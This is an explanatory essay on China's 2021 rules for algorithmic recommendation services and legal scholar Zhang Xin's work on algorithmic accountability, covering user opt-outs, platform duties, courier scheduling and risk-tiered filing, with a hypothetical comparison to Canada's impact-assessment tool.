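# Zhang Xin on China's 2021 rules for recommendation algorithms

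## What are the Provisions, and how does Zhang Xin approach them?

The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services ("the Provisions") are Chinese rules on how online services may use algorithms to choose what people see. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. The Provisions give users some control over personalised feeds and place duties on the companies that run them. Services that can sway public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the CAC.

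Zhang Xin (张欣) is a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing. She studies algorithmic accountability, the arrangements that make someone explain, justify and answer for what an algorithm does. She began writing about it before the Provisions existed, and most of her work concerns regulation more generally.

### What the rules cover

A short-video app has far more clips than anyone could watch, so its software has to pick the next one. It uses a record of which clips the user has finished, skipped or liked, along with facts such as age, region and type of phone. Engineers call each of these items a feature. The software uses the features to estimate how likely the user is to enjoy each available clip, plays the one with the highest estimate, records the user's reaction and estimates again.

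In *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated from Chinese, the IT professional Xiong Jie compares this to betting on a die. Before the first throw, a six has a one-in-six chance. After twenty sixes in a row, any normal person would suspect that the die is loaded and bet on another six.

The simplest program of this kind, a linear regression, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each cooking clip finished this week counts for 2 and each one skipped counts for −1. A user who finished five and skipped three then gets a score of 2 × 5 − 1 × 3 = 7 for the next cooking clip, and anyone who can read the weights can see why it appeared. Deep learning passes the features through many layers of intermediate calculation. It extracts more from the data, but the intermediate values often correspond to nothing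 in the real world. Xiong reports that engineers often do not know why such a model works, which is a problem for any law that requires an explanation. Companies also derive new features from old ones, for instance by labelling someone a big spender based on a phone model and a shopping list. Under the Provisions, labels like this are "user tags" when a platform uses them to choose what to show.

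Feeds are only part of what the rules cover. Article 2, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from a Stanford University project, lists five types of algorithm that provide information to users. A single video app might use four of them:

- generating or synthesising content, as a face-swap filter does;
- pushing personalised content, as the main feed does;
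- ranking and selecting, as a list of trending clips does;
- searching and filtering, as the search box does.

The fifth type is dispatching and decision-making. China Justice Observer's *China Strengthens Regulation of Algorithm Recommendation Services from TikTok and Other Providers* (2022) gives the example of Meituan, a platform whose algorithms schedule gig workers. So under the Provisions, an app that assigns a courier's next order is making an algorithmic recommendation. The list ends with "and other such", which leaves regulators some room to add to it.

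### From a news app to a four-agency order

The push for regulation began with Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance created in 2012. It gave each reader a personalised stream of stories, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) begins with a December 2016 interview in which ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, described the app as a neutral platform, declined to instil values in its readers and saw no need for an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied later that month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. It complained of vulgar content, "information cocoons" that cut readers off from other views, and harm to copyright and creators.

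After the press coverage, the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017. Two days later the app replaced its social news channel with a default feed of news in line with the party's message. A January 2018 event at which ByteDance explained how its algorithm worked did not help much. In April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which hosted jokes and memes. Zhang Yiming apologised in public.

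Sheehan thinks the main problem was that the party couldn't hold a person responsible for what Toutiao featured. With newspapers and even websites, it could always find someone who had decided to feature a story, but Toutiao gave that decision to an algorithm. The concern was accountability to the party for content. The parts of the Provisions closer to Zhang Xin's interests, on user rights and business practices, seem to have been added later, while officials and outsiders were debating what the rules should contain. The clearest example is work scheduling. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery algorithms exploited and endangered couriers. The public was furious, and within a year the planned rules included a provision on the subject.

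The CAC had meanwhile been trying lighter measures. In 2019 it got an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which drafted a self-discipline pledge for companies and technical requirements for recommendation in news and finance. In December 2019 it issued broad rules on online content that already required platforms to intervene manually in trending-topic lists. On 27 August 2021 it released a draft of the Provisions under its own name alone, with comments due by 26 September (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, 2021).

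Four bodies signed the final order, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). The Cyberspace Administration (CAC) adopted the rules at a meeting on 16 November, with the agreement of the State Administration for Market Regulation and the ministries of public security and of industry and information technology. Graham Webster, who compared the draft and final texts for DigiChina, found new articles on fake news, older users and anti-competitive conduct. The article on anti-competitive conduct probably reflects the market regulator's involvement. The CAC kept the coordinating role. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a legal commentary the CAC published in March 2022, identifies another addition, a duty for companies to set up internal ethics review.

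The final Provisions also dropped the draft's explicit ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Article 10 now bars only tags built on unlawful or harmful information. The Provisions still address one form of discrimination, because Article 21 keeps a separate ban on unreasonable price differences between consumers.

### A rule below the statutes

China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the Provisions as a departmental rule. In China, the national legislature passes statutes, the State Council (the central government's cabinet) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, in descending order of authority. The four agencies can therefore amend the Provisions without going to the legislature, but they cannot override its statutes. Article 1 names three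 statutes as the Provisions' basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Under Article 2, a statute or administrative regulation prevails wherever it differs from the Provisions.

The ranking affects which rules a user can rely on. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which dates from the same month as the CAC's draft, already governs automated decisions about individuals and gives users the right to an option without personal targeting. Users who want that option can therefore rely on a statute as well as on the Provisions, but Article 24 doesn't cover deleting particular tags, so users who want to do that have to rely on the departmental rule.

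Penalties follow the same order. If a platform offers no opt-out, Article 31 directs regulators first to the penalties in statutes and administrative regulations, and provides a fallback only where those have none. For a scheduling algorithm that denies couriers their rest, Article 32 sets no penalty of its own and refers the agencies to whatever other laws and rules cover the matter.

### Zhang Xin's work

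Zhang Xin is a common name in China, so articles under that name may not all be by the same person. Yang and Liu (2024) identify her as an associate professor of law at UIBE in *AI revolution*, a *China Daily* feature that UIBE reproduces on its news site. The database record for Zhang's *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* (2024), an article on types of algorithmic fairness, also lists UIBE's law school. The records for two other articles, one from 2019 on the right to explanation and one from 2023 on generative AI, give the name but no employer. Both are probably hers, because the 2023 article makes an argument that she repeats in the interview, and the 2019 article appeared in 中外法学, the Peking University law journal that published the fairness article five years later.

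None of these texts is a commentary on the Provisions. The 2019 article is two years older than the rules, the 2023 and 2024 articles assess Chinese regulation as a whole, and the interview is about generative AI. Her 2021 article is about algorithmic impact assessment, a general regulatory tool for the structured review of an algorithm's likely effects. Her view of any particular article in the Provisions must therefore be inferred from her broader arguments. The CAC's March 2022 commentary discusses the rules directly, but it has no named author and is evidence only of what the regulator chose to publish.

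Zhang's 2019 article, *演算法解釋權與演算法治理路徑研究*, shows her starting point most clearly. It is about the right to explanation, a person's right to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them. Zhang values this right because it respects people's autonomy and keeps algorithmic harm from spreading to others. She also treats it as the basis for "technological due process". Due process is a public-law idea about what the state owes people when it decides something against them. Applying it to software implies that an algorithm can hold a kind of power over the people it sorts, even when a private company runs it. If so, compensating people after they are harmed is not enough, and the law must also govern how the system is designed and used.

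In Zhang's reading, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains only a weakened right to explanation, vaguely worded and narrow in scope, although other rights and mandatory impact assessments strengthen it in practice. For China, she proposed specifying when a person can invoke the right and what they should then receive. The standard would vary by field and by how deeply the algorithm is embedded in social life. A rejected loan application would then presumably require a fuller explanation than an odd video recommendation. The Provisions later included a duty to explain, but only for algorithms with a major influence on users' rights and interests, and Article 17 does not define "major".

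Her later work is more critical of the Chinese framework. Zhang (2023), in *Algorithmic governance Challenges and Governance Supervision in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes European Union regulation as based on risk, American regulation as based on applications, and Chinese regulation as based on subjects. "Subject" (主体) presumably means the party that bears the duties. The Provisions fit this description well, since sixteen of the seventeen articles in the chapters on platform conduct and user rights open with the words "algorithmic recommendation service providers". But Article 23 has regulators grade providers by factors such as number of users and degree of interference in behaviour, which looks much like risk-based regulation.

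She argues that all three models date from a "1.0 era" of AI built for particular tasks, and that none works well for large general-purpose AI models. She wants regulators to share authority more openly, combine different methods and keep their measures consistent.

In the fairness article, Zhang turns from the type of technology to the quality of the rules. She separates fairness to individuals from fairness to groups, and looks for both at the start, in the process and in the outcome. By that measure, she finds Chinese norms unsystematic, hard to apply, lopsided and short of tools. She proposes non-discrimination as a minimum, supplemented by a list of protected characteristics that changes over time and differs by context, a predictable test for discrimination, and impact assessments that consider whether an algorithm is necessary as well as lawful. The ban on discriminatory tags that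 was dropped from the draft would have been a small step in this direction, but regulators might have struggled to apply it without such a list or test.

By January 2024 she had turned to generative AI. She told Yang and Liu that it makes older problems such as privacy violations and bias harder to detect and remedy, and adds new ones such as false information and lost jobs. She also said it overturns regulatory frameworks designed for narrow AI. The Provisions already include generating and synthesising content among their five types of algorithm, but she evidently does not think this settles how to regulate the technology. She expected more binding law, because self-regulation by companies had proved insufficient. She also expected AI to be used to regulate AI, and developing countries to play a larger role.

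UIBE's Chinese introduction to the feature includes a proposal, missing from the English article, for a governance framework fitted to the AI industry's value chain. It gives no details. Such a framework would presumably divide duties among the firms that supply data, train a model and build a product on it, whereas the Provisions place almost all duties on the company that provides the service to users.

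## What can users demand, and is the opt-out enough?

Chapter III of the Provisions contains most of what a user can ask of a platform. Three of its articles apply to everyone, and the other four protect minors, older people, workers and consumers.

Article 16 requires a provider to tell users "in a clear manner" about its algorithmic recommendation and to publish the service's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner" (DigiChina translation). Everyone gets the same notice. A short-video app could probably comply by publishing a page that explains that it ranks clips by predicted interest, using viewing history, likes and region, but users couldn't learn from it why a particular clip appeared.

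Article 17 requires providers to give users an opt-out, a way to choose or delete user tags, and an explanation when an algorithm has a "major influence" on their rights and interests. Article 22 also requires them to have a complaints channel. They must publish the procedure and the time limit for replying, but they set that limit themselves. Under Article 30, anyone can also report a violation to the CAC or another responsible agency.

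### One user turns off the feed

Article 17 lets the provider choose between two kinds of opt-out, so what a user gets depends on the app. The provider can offer results that don't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns algorithmic recommendation off, but it doesn't have to offer both.

If the app offers untargeted results, it has to stop using a user's tags and record of likes to pick clips for her. It can still show her an endless feed of the day's most popular clips or the newest uploads.

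If an app lets users switch off algorithmic recommendation, it must "immediately cease providing related services" when a user does so. Read literally, this would remove the search box and the trending list too, because Article 2 counts ranking, searching and filtering as algorithmic recommendation. The app would have little left to show. The drafters probably meant only the personalised feed. Xiong Jie, whose article CSIS translated, tried the switches on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao around the time the rules took effect. Xiong describes the usual label as something like "turn off personalized recommendations", which fits the narrower reading.

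The Provisions don't define "personal characteristics". A user's age surely counts, but it is less clear whether her city does. It is also unclear whether, after she opts out, the app may follow one noodle recipe video with another, since that recommendation is based on both the video and her decision to watch it.

If a user with a year of viewing history opts out, Article 17 limits what the app may use to choose clips for her, but doesn't require it to delete that history or stop adding to it. If she turned personalisation back on after a month, the app could resume with an extra month of data. To get the history erased, she would have to rely on general data protection law.

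Deleting tags has a similar weakness. She can remove a "big spender" tag, but the company still has the data behind it, and nothing in Article 17 stops the company from deriving the same tag again. A deep-learning model may also detect tastes that never become readable tags, so the tags on her settings page may be a small part of what the app has inferred.

Users also have to find the opt-out switch. Xiong, an IT professional, needed a fair amount of time to find it in several major apps, even when looking for it on purpose. Xiong suggests following the EU in requiring express permission before personalisation starts, and worries that companies will pressure users to leave it on. In *Algorithmic Paradoxes and Institutional Responses* (2022), the legal scholar Xu Ke and the economist Cheng Hua instead prefer a convenient opt-out, because people who agree at the start often don't know what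 they are agreeing to. That seems right about most consent pop-ups, but hidden switches are a more serious problem if users have to rely on opting out.

### What Article 24 adds

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law overlaps with the Provisions. Under its second paragraph, a company that pushes information or marketing to people by automated means must offer an untargeted option or a convenient way to refuse, much as in Article 17 of the Provisions. Under its third paragraph, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests. They can also refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means, a right the Provisions don't include.

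The cooking fan probably can't use it against her feed. Niu and Chen (2024), in *Perfection of the Rights Confrontation Mechanism of Automatic Decision-making*, read "major influence" as a substantial negative effect on a person's rights and duties. Dull clips wouldn't meet that standard, though an automatic ban might if she earned her living from the account.

*The Legitimacy and Realization of Right to Refusing Solely Automated Decision-making* (Wang Yuan, 2022) explains that EU law generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated means, then allows exceptions. Chinese law instead leaves it to the individual to object. Wang Yuan thinks companies should have a duty to involve a human, partly because that makes it clearer who is responsible. Another reason for such a duty is that people who don't know software rejected them have no reason to object.

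The right to an explanation is hard to apply even for people who know about it. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024), Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, who work at a district court in Shanghai, find that the wording is vague and that judges have no detailed rules for reviewing explanations. They propose that a court first ask whether the decision had a major influence, then check whether the explanation's content is lawful and reasonable and whether it is detailed enough for the setting, and then turn to ordinary civil liability. Courts could use the same steps for Article 17, which has nearly the same trigger and is just as vague.

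### Article 17 and Zhang Xin's argument

Article 17 only partly meets what Zhang Xin asked for in 2019. It gives a rough test for when a provider "shall give an explanation", but doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be or how soon the provider must give it. It also frames the explanation as the company's duty, whereas Article 24 gives the individual a right to demand one.

Zhang's idea of technological due process requires more than the rules provide. Due process usually means notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision before someone who can change it. Articles 16 and 17 give users general notice, and reasons in serious cases. Users can contest a decision only through Article 22, which sends their complaint to the company that made the decision and doesn't require a person to review it. Zhang's argument therefore seems to support a right not to be bound by automated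 decisions as well, since reasons are of limited use to someone who can't get the outcome changed.

The opt-out doesn't fill this gap. It suits users who don't want an algorithm to sort them, but someone who has already lost an account needs reasons and a review, which turning off personalised clips doesn't provide.

Yang Jianxun of Xiamen University (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作*, works out in more detail who should be able to demand an explanation. Yang separates public uses of algorithms from private ones and puts platforms in between. For public uses, anyone whose basic rights suffer, even indirectly, could demand an explanation. For private uses, only people who have a specific legal relationship with the decision-maker and whose interests are significantly affected could do so. Yang applies the private test to platforms, but would also let basic rights limit what platforms do. This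 fits Zhang's view of algorithms as a form of private power, but it would still exclude some people with good reason to complain. If a feed spread a false clip about someone who had no account, that person probably couldn't demand an explanation.

An explanation covers only one decision, so individual rights also need institutional support, such as the impact assessments that Zhang credits in the EU. A woman who asks why an app shows her low-paid jobs might learn that her browsing history was the cause, but not that the app shows better jobs to men with similar histories. Finding that out requires comparing many users, which only the company or an outside auditor with access can do. Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, likewise recommends adding algorithm audits and strengthening public and private enforcement.

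### Is transparency worth demanding?

Shen Weiwei, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks enthusiasm for transparency has gone too far. In *算法透明原则的迷思*, Shen (2019) defines transparency narrowly as advance disclosure of things like source code, input data and outputs, and argues that it is often not feasible. If an airport published the algorithm that picks passengers for extra screening, terrorists could plan around it. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, its system for ranking search results, and spam sites used them to climb the rankings until Google stopped publishing them. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets and personal data.

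Shen's second argument is that disclosure often achieves little even where it is feasible. Most people can't read code. Experts can, but the parts of a large system interact in ways that are hard to predict, and a model that learns from each click may have changed by the time anyone examines it. A company can also hide the important facts among irrelevant ones. Faults can go unnoticed even in open-source code, as the Heartbleed security flaw did for two years. And a passenger picked for an airport search can't tell whether staff followed the published rule. Shen would therefore rely mainly on holding companies responsible afterwards, and use transparency as a supplement where it suits the case, as with voting machines.

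Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Article 16. It requires a description of principles and mechanisms, which reveals much less than source code, so gaming and trade secrets are smaller worries. The point about understanding still applies, since a general description of a feed won't help someone contest a ban. But Shen's alternative also depends on some transparency, because holding a company responsible for what its algorithm did requires evidence, most of which is on the company's own servers.

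An Jincheng, who teaches at the same university, answers Shen in *算法透明层次论* (2023), arguing that transparency can work even where legal accountability fails. An's example is Meituan, whose delivery-time algorithm reportedly squeezed couriers. It would have been difficult to build a legal case from those reports, but the company disclosed and changed the algorithm to protect its image. The example is weaker than An suggests, because journalists had put pressure on Meituan before it disclosed anything.

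The better part of An's answer is technical. A company can explain one result to the person it affects without explaining the whole model or disclosing its code. One way is to change an input slightly and see whether the result changes. In the scoring example from the previous section, a user finished five cooking clips and skipped three, so cooking scored 7 and would beat a football clip that scored 4. If she had finished three and skipped five, cooking would have scored 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1, and the football clip would have played. The app can tell her that a different viewing history would have changed the result without revealing any of the weights. If the model keeps learning, the app would have to save the version used for that choice. An accepts that explaining opaque models costs companies extra.

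An would match the strictness of each rule to its purpose and to the available techniques. Companies could choose whether to publish source code but would be expected to explain a refusal. Where a rule depends on explanation techniques, companies would have to follow a fixed procedure but could decide the technical details. An criticises the final Provisions for merely "encouraging" transparency, which the draft had required. This criticism is right about Article 12, which covers how platforms search, rank and display content, but Article 16 is still mandatory. An argues more persuasively that duties to notify people deserve strict compliance but lack serious penalties. Under the Provisions, the fallback fine for breaching Articles 16, 17 or 22 is at most 100,000 yuan.

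Xu and Cheng also propose different levels of transparency. Companies would tell users which core algorithms they use and why, and describe in plain language how the algorithms work. If a user disputed a result, the company would explain how the user's data led to it, and a person would review the result. Article 16 of the Provisions covers most of the general information, and Article 17 covers the individual explanation when the effect is major, but the Provisions have no equivalent of the human review.

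### What users want and what they do

Xu (who teaches at the same university as Zhang) and Cheng ran their survey in December 2021, before the Provisions took effect. They sent 15 million questionnaires through the payment app Alipay and a survey site, and received 6,941 valid replies, fewer than one for every 2,000. Two-thirds of the respondents were men. Xu and Cheng defend the sample by pointing to its wide range of ages, regions and incomes. With so few replies, though, the percentages are a poor guide to Chinese internet users as a whole. Comparisons within the sample are probably safer.

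About 79% of respondents thought algorithms posed some risk to users' interests, and 60% thought recommendation invaded their privacy. But 56% were unsure whether companies used algorithms, and only 7% wanted everyone to see the same advertisements. Xu and Cheng call this mismatch the "algorithm paradox", naming it after the privacy paradox, in which people who say they value privacy give their data away anyway.

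They suggest that companies may steer users through default settings and obscure language, or that users may decide the convenience is worth the risk. How to judge the opt-out depends on which explanation is right. A switch that few people use may still be working well if the others leave personalisation on because they like it, but if they leave it on because it is the default, low use reveals little about what they want. The survey can't settle this because it relied on self-reports and didn't observe behaviour.

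The paradox may also be smaller than it sounds. More than 45% of respondents said they usually turn off personalised recommendation to avoid harm. And someone can think targeted advertising is risky and still prefer it to random advertising.

The answers on explanation are less ambiguous. Only 7% thought companies had no need to explain their algorithms, while 54% wanted a simple explanation and 38% a detailed one. 76% of respondents wanted a person to check any result they disputed, such as a credit score.

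The survey also suggests that more educated users will benefit more from rights that people must exercise for themselves. Respondents with more education were more likely to turn personalisation off. Among those with at most a high-school education, 23% were content to let the company choose their tags, compared with about 13% of university graduates. Only 8% of all respondents had read any of the relevant rules. More than half (53%) had never reported harmful content, and two-thirds of those who had reported it saw no less of it afterwards. Xu and Cheng conclude that giving individuals information and choices isn't enough, and that regulators must set limits themselves.

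In a smaller study, *The Impact of Personalized Content Recommendation Close on Continuous Use Intention*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) followed 53 long-term social media users for three days with personalisation off, using phone questionnaires and interviews. Users found the content worse and more repetitive. They felt anxious and worn out, became less absorbed in the app and were less willing to keep using it.

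This may not show that users need personalisation, though a platform could cite it as proof. Someone who switches personalisation off because she scrolls too much may want to be less absorbed. Three days is a short time, and much of the discomfort may come from the sudden change. The company also partly determines the quality of an untargeted feed, and has little commercial reason to make it good. Wang and colleagues recommend several levels of personalisation instead of a single switch, to avoid what they call abstinence reactions. Article 17 seems to allow this if one of the levels is completely untargeted.

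Neither study measured how many people have used the switch since March 2022. The platforms can count this, but Articles 16 and 17 don't require them to publish the figure.

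## What must platforms do, and how are algorithms sorted by risk?

Most of a platform's duties under the Provisions apply whether or not users complain. They cover how a company checks its algorithms, what it promotes, how it treats competitors and what it owes to minors, older people, workers and consumers. Services that can sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC.

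### Checks inside the company

Article 7 makes each provider primarily responsible for the security of its algorithms. The provider must have procedures for reviewing how the algorithms work and for handling ethics, data protection, fraud and emergencies. It must also have enough specialist staff for the size of its service. Article 8 requires regular checks of the algorithms' mechanisms, models, data and results, and bars models that lead users into addiction or overspending.

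If a video app trains its feed to maximise viewing time, a review of the model might show that it predicts viewing time accurately but miss that some users now watch until four in the morning. A review of the results might reveal this. Article 8 covers both kinds of review, but it doesn't define addiction, set how often companies must run the checks or require companies to publish them. In an interview with the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2022), the expert Zheng Hao wanted reviews to check whether an algorithm is fair and transparent and uses no more data than it needs. Article 5 encourages industry bodies to write more detailed standards. The Internet Society of China issued one for recommendation algorithms, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), which took effect that December.

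### What platforms must promote

Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", in the DigiChina translation. "Positive energy" is an official phrase for uplifting material that fits the party's line. Article 11 requires platforms to actively show approved material in the most visible parts of a service, such as the first screen, trending searches and pop-up windows, and to have a way for staff to intervene there. An algorithm's score for a particular user therefore can't be the only thing that determines what she sees when she opens the app.

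Under the Provisions, a platform that finds unlawful information must stop it from spreading, delete it or otherwise deal with it, keep records and report it to the authorities. For information that is harmful but not unlawful, Article 9 refers to the CAC's 2019 content rules. Platforms that carry news need a permit, and under Article 13 they can't distribute news from organisations the state has not approved.

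Article 12 only encourages platforms to vary what people see, which could help someone whose feed has filled up with one subject. It mentions breaking up runs of similar items and removing duplicates (去重 in the official Chinese text, which the DigiChina translation incorrectly gives as "content de-weighting").

### Manipulation and competition

Article 14 bars platforms from using algorithms to create fake accounts, likes or comments. It also bars them from hiding information, rigging rankings or controlling trending searches to influence public opinion or avoid supervision. But Article 11 requires platforms to intervene in some of the same lists. The two kinds of intervention may look the same to users, but they seem to differ in purpose. A platform that moves an official story up the trending list is doing what Article 11 requires, while one that buries a story about its own data breach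 is probably violating Article 14.

Article 15 bars platforms from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict other companies or disrupt their lawful services. A shopping app that made a rival's links stop working, for example, could violate this rule. Sheehan connects the article to the market regulator's wider campaign against large platforms between 2020 and 2022, which ended in changes to China's competition laws.

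### Minors, older people and consumers

Article 18 requires platforms to develop modes suited to minors. It bars them from using recommendation to get minors addicted and from pushing content that could lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour or pick up bad habits. Having a special mode doesn't guarantee that minors are protected. A legal commentary from early 2022, translated by CSIS, cites tests in which a research centre at the news outlet Nandu found advertising links to adult content on the home page of an audio app's youth mode.

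Article 19 requires platforms to take account of older people's everyday needs, such as travel, medical care and shopping, and to watch for online fraud.

Article 21 deals with what Chinese consumers call "big data swindling", the use of personal data to charge some customers more than others. In a Nandu survey from November 2020, cited in the same commentary, 73% of respondents opposed it. The article bars "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms based on people's preferences or buying habits, but doesn't define "unreasonable". Charging a loyal customer more because she rarely compares prices is surely unreasonable, but most people would probably accept a discount for new customers, which also depends on buying history.

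### How a magazine article produced the worker clause

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". About 6 million people were delivering food in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98% of the market. Their software assigned orders, chose routes, set deadlines and determined pay. According to Sheehan, competition often led the companies to tune the software for the shortest delivery times and lowest pay possible. The article drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists and described riders running red lights to avoid being late. One of them, Wei Lai, saw a bus kill another rider at a junction but didn't stop, because his own order was overdue.

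The companies responded quickly but modestly. Ele.me let customers agree to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time. Many commentators said these changes only shifted the burden to customers. In July 2021 seven government agencies told delivery platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm" when setting deadlines. The CAC's draft, with its worker clause, followed in August. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted the clause.

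Article 20 of the final rules requires platforms that schedule work to protect workers' rights to pay, rest and leave. They must also "establish and improve" their algorithms for allocating orders, calculating pay, setting hours, and rewarding and penalising workers. Article 20 sets no maximum hours or minimum delivery time.

Meituan has since said in a public filing that its software makes four estimates of each delivery time and uses the longest. This gives riders more time, but even the longest estimate might be too short if all four are based on trips on which riders ran red lights. Sheehan didn't measure whether conditions improved, but reports anecdotal evidence that the work is still gruelling and precarious.

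The commentary translated by CSIS expressed hope that riders would no longer have to depend on viral articles for protection. But Article 20 gives them few means of protecting themselves. It doesn't require platforms to consult riders about deadlines, and police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes in the years before the article appeared.

### Tiered and classified management

Article 23 tells the CAC and other agencies to set up tiered and classified management, so that supervision depends on the kind of service and the risk it carries. The official text lists five criteria:

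- the service's public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation;
- the category of content;
- the number of users;
- the importance of the data the algorithm processes;
- the degree to which it interferes with users' behaviour.

The list ends with 等 ("etc."), so the agencies can add to it. Article 23 doesn't specify weights, thresholds, the number of tiers, or what a company in a higher tier would have to do.

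It is also unclear whether the agencies are supposed to grade algorithms or providers. The article calls for a system for managing algorithms, but then has the agencies grade providers. A company like Meituan uses one algorithm to rank restaurants and another to schedule riders, and a single grade for the whole company would hide the different risks they carry.

Zhang supports sorting algorithms by risk because it lets regulators apply different rules to different algorithms and carry out filing in an orderly way. This is sensible, since a recipe search and a national news feed don't need the same supervision. But agencies must decide how much each criterion matters, which the Provisions leave open.

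### Filing and security assessment

The first criterion is the only one with specific consequences in the Provisions. A provider whose service has public opinion or mobilisation capacity must file with the algorithm registry within ten working days of starting the service. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it plans to make public. The provider has ten working days to update any details that change, and twenty to cancel the filing if the service closes.

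Regulators then have 30 working days to accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish it. The company must display the number prominently and link to the published information. If documents are missing, regulators refuse the filing and explain why. Article 25 makes completeness the only test, so a filing number doesn't mean anyone has found the algorithm safe. The service may have been running for about eight weeks before it receives a number.

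Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment, but refers to other state rules for the details. Article 28 lets regulators assess and inspect any provider themselves and set deadlines for fixing problems. Providers must keep network logs and supply technical help and data.

So much depends on whether an algorithm has public opinion or mobilisation capacity, which the Provisions don't define. A news feed surely has it. A courier-dispatch system is a harder case, but Meituan and Ele.me have both filed theirs, which suggests a broad reading. The test may also miss algorithms that shape the news before it reaches a feed. *论新闻生产算法影响评估机制的构建* (2024), an article on algorithms in news production, argues that national rules fail to cover many of these. It proposes identifying who could be harmed, combining several factors into a risk grade and basing the duties on that grade.

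### Zhang Xin's proposal for impact assessment

Zhang Xin's 2021 article on algorithmic impact assessment predates the CAC's draft, but it offers a standard for judging Article 23 and the registry. Drawing on the United States and Canada, she bases assessment on a system's technical architecture, the dimensions of its impact, and accountability. An assessor would need to know how the system works, whom it affects and how, and who answers for the results. For China, she proposes combining companies' internal assessments with external ones.

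There is good reason to involve both creators and outsiders in assessment. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) points out that assessment relies on expertise and information that only a project's creators have, so outsiders can't do it alone. But the creators have an interest in reporting that their product is low-risk.

The Provisions include a form of both internal and external assessment, through companies' self-assessment reports and the regulators' assessment under Article 28. Neither has to involve independent experts or the people affected, and the Provisions don't specify what a self-assessment should examine. Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* (2024), finds that China had no clear framework for such assessments until February 2024, when a national standards committee published technical requirements for generative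 AI. By then, companies had been writing self-assessment reports for almost two years.

Jia compares three possible models. The first comes from environmental impact assessment, and the American research institute AI Now adapted it for public bodies in 2018. It sets stricter requirements for projects with greater impact, involves the public and compares alternatives, but it can be cumbersome and expose trade secrets. The second comes from EU data protection law and relies on cooperation between companies and regulators. Companies decide what to publish, so the regulator may become too close to them. The third is Canada's questionnaire.

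### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the second set of points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

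- Level I (little or no impact): 0–25%;
- Level II (moderate): 26–50%;
- Level III (high): 51–75%;
- Level IV (very high): 76–100%.

In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps prioritise active claims scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which required no outside review.

Departments answer the questions at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final results. From Level II upwards, they also need a peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) sets the minimum at one expert for Levels II and III and two for Level IV. Reviewers first check the department's answers against the evidence. If the questionnaire needs updating, they pause the review until the department has updated it. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary,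 before the system goes live. Zhang proposed a similar mix of internal and external assessment.

### A hypothetical comparison

The example below uses invented marks for two invented services, a news feed with 50 million readers and a dispatch system that schedules a million couriers.

Article 23 has no scoring system, so suppose a regulator gives each service up to five marks per criterion. The feed gets 5 for public opinion, 5 for content, 5 for number of users, 3 for data and 3 for interference in behaviour, a total of 21. The dispatch system gets 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 in the same order, a total of 14. It scores lower on the first three criteria because it publishes almost nothing and has fewer users, but it gets full marks for interference in behaviour because it tells couriers where to go and how fast.

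With equal weights, the feed ranks higher than the dispatch system. It leads by ten marks on the first three criteria and trails by three on the last two, so the last two would have to count more than 3.3 times as much to reverse the order. Couriers probably count as "users", because Article 2 covers dispatching only as a way to provide information to users, but Article 20 calls them workers. If they aren't users, the dispatch system loses most of its marks for interference.

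Canada's questionnaire could produce the opposite ranking:

| Risk area | Maximum | News feed | Dispatch system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 8 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 14 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 169 | 72 | 98 |
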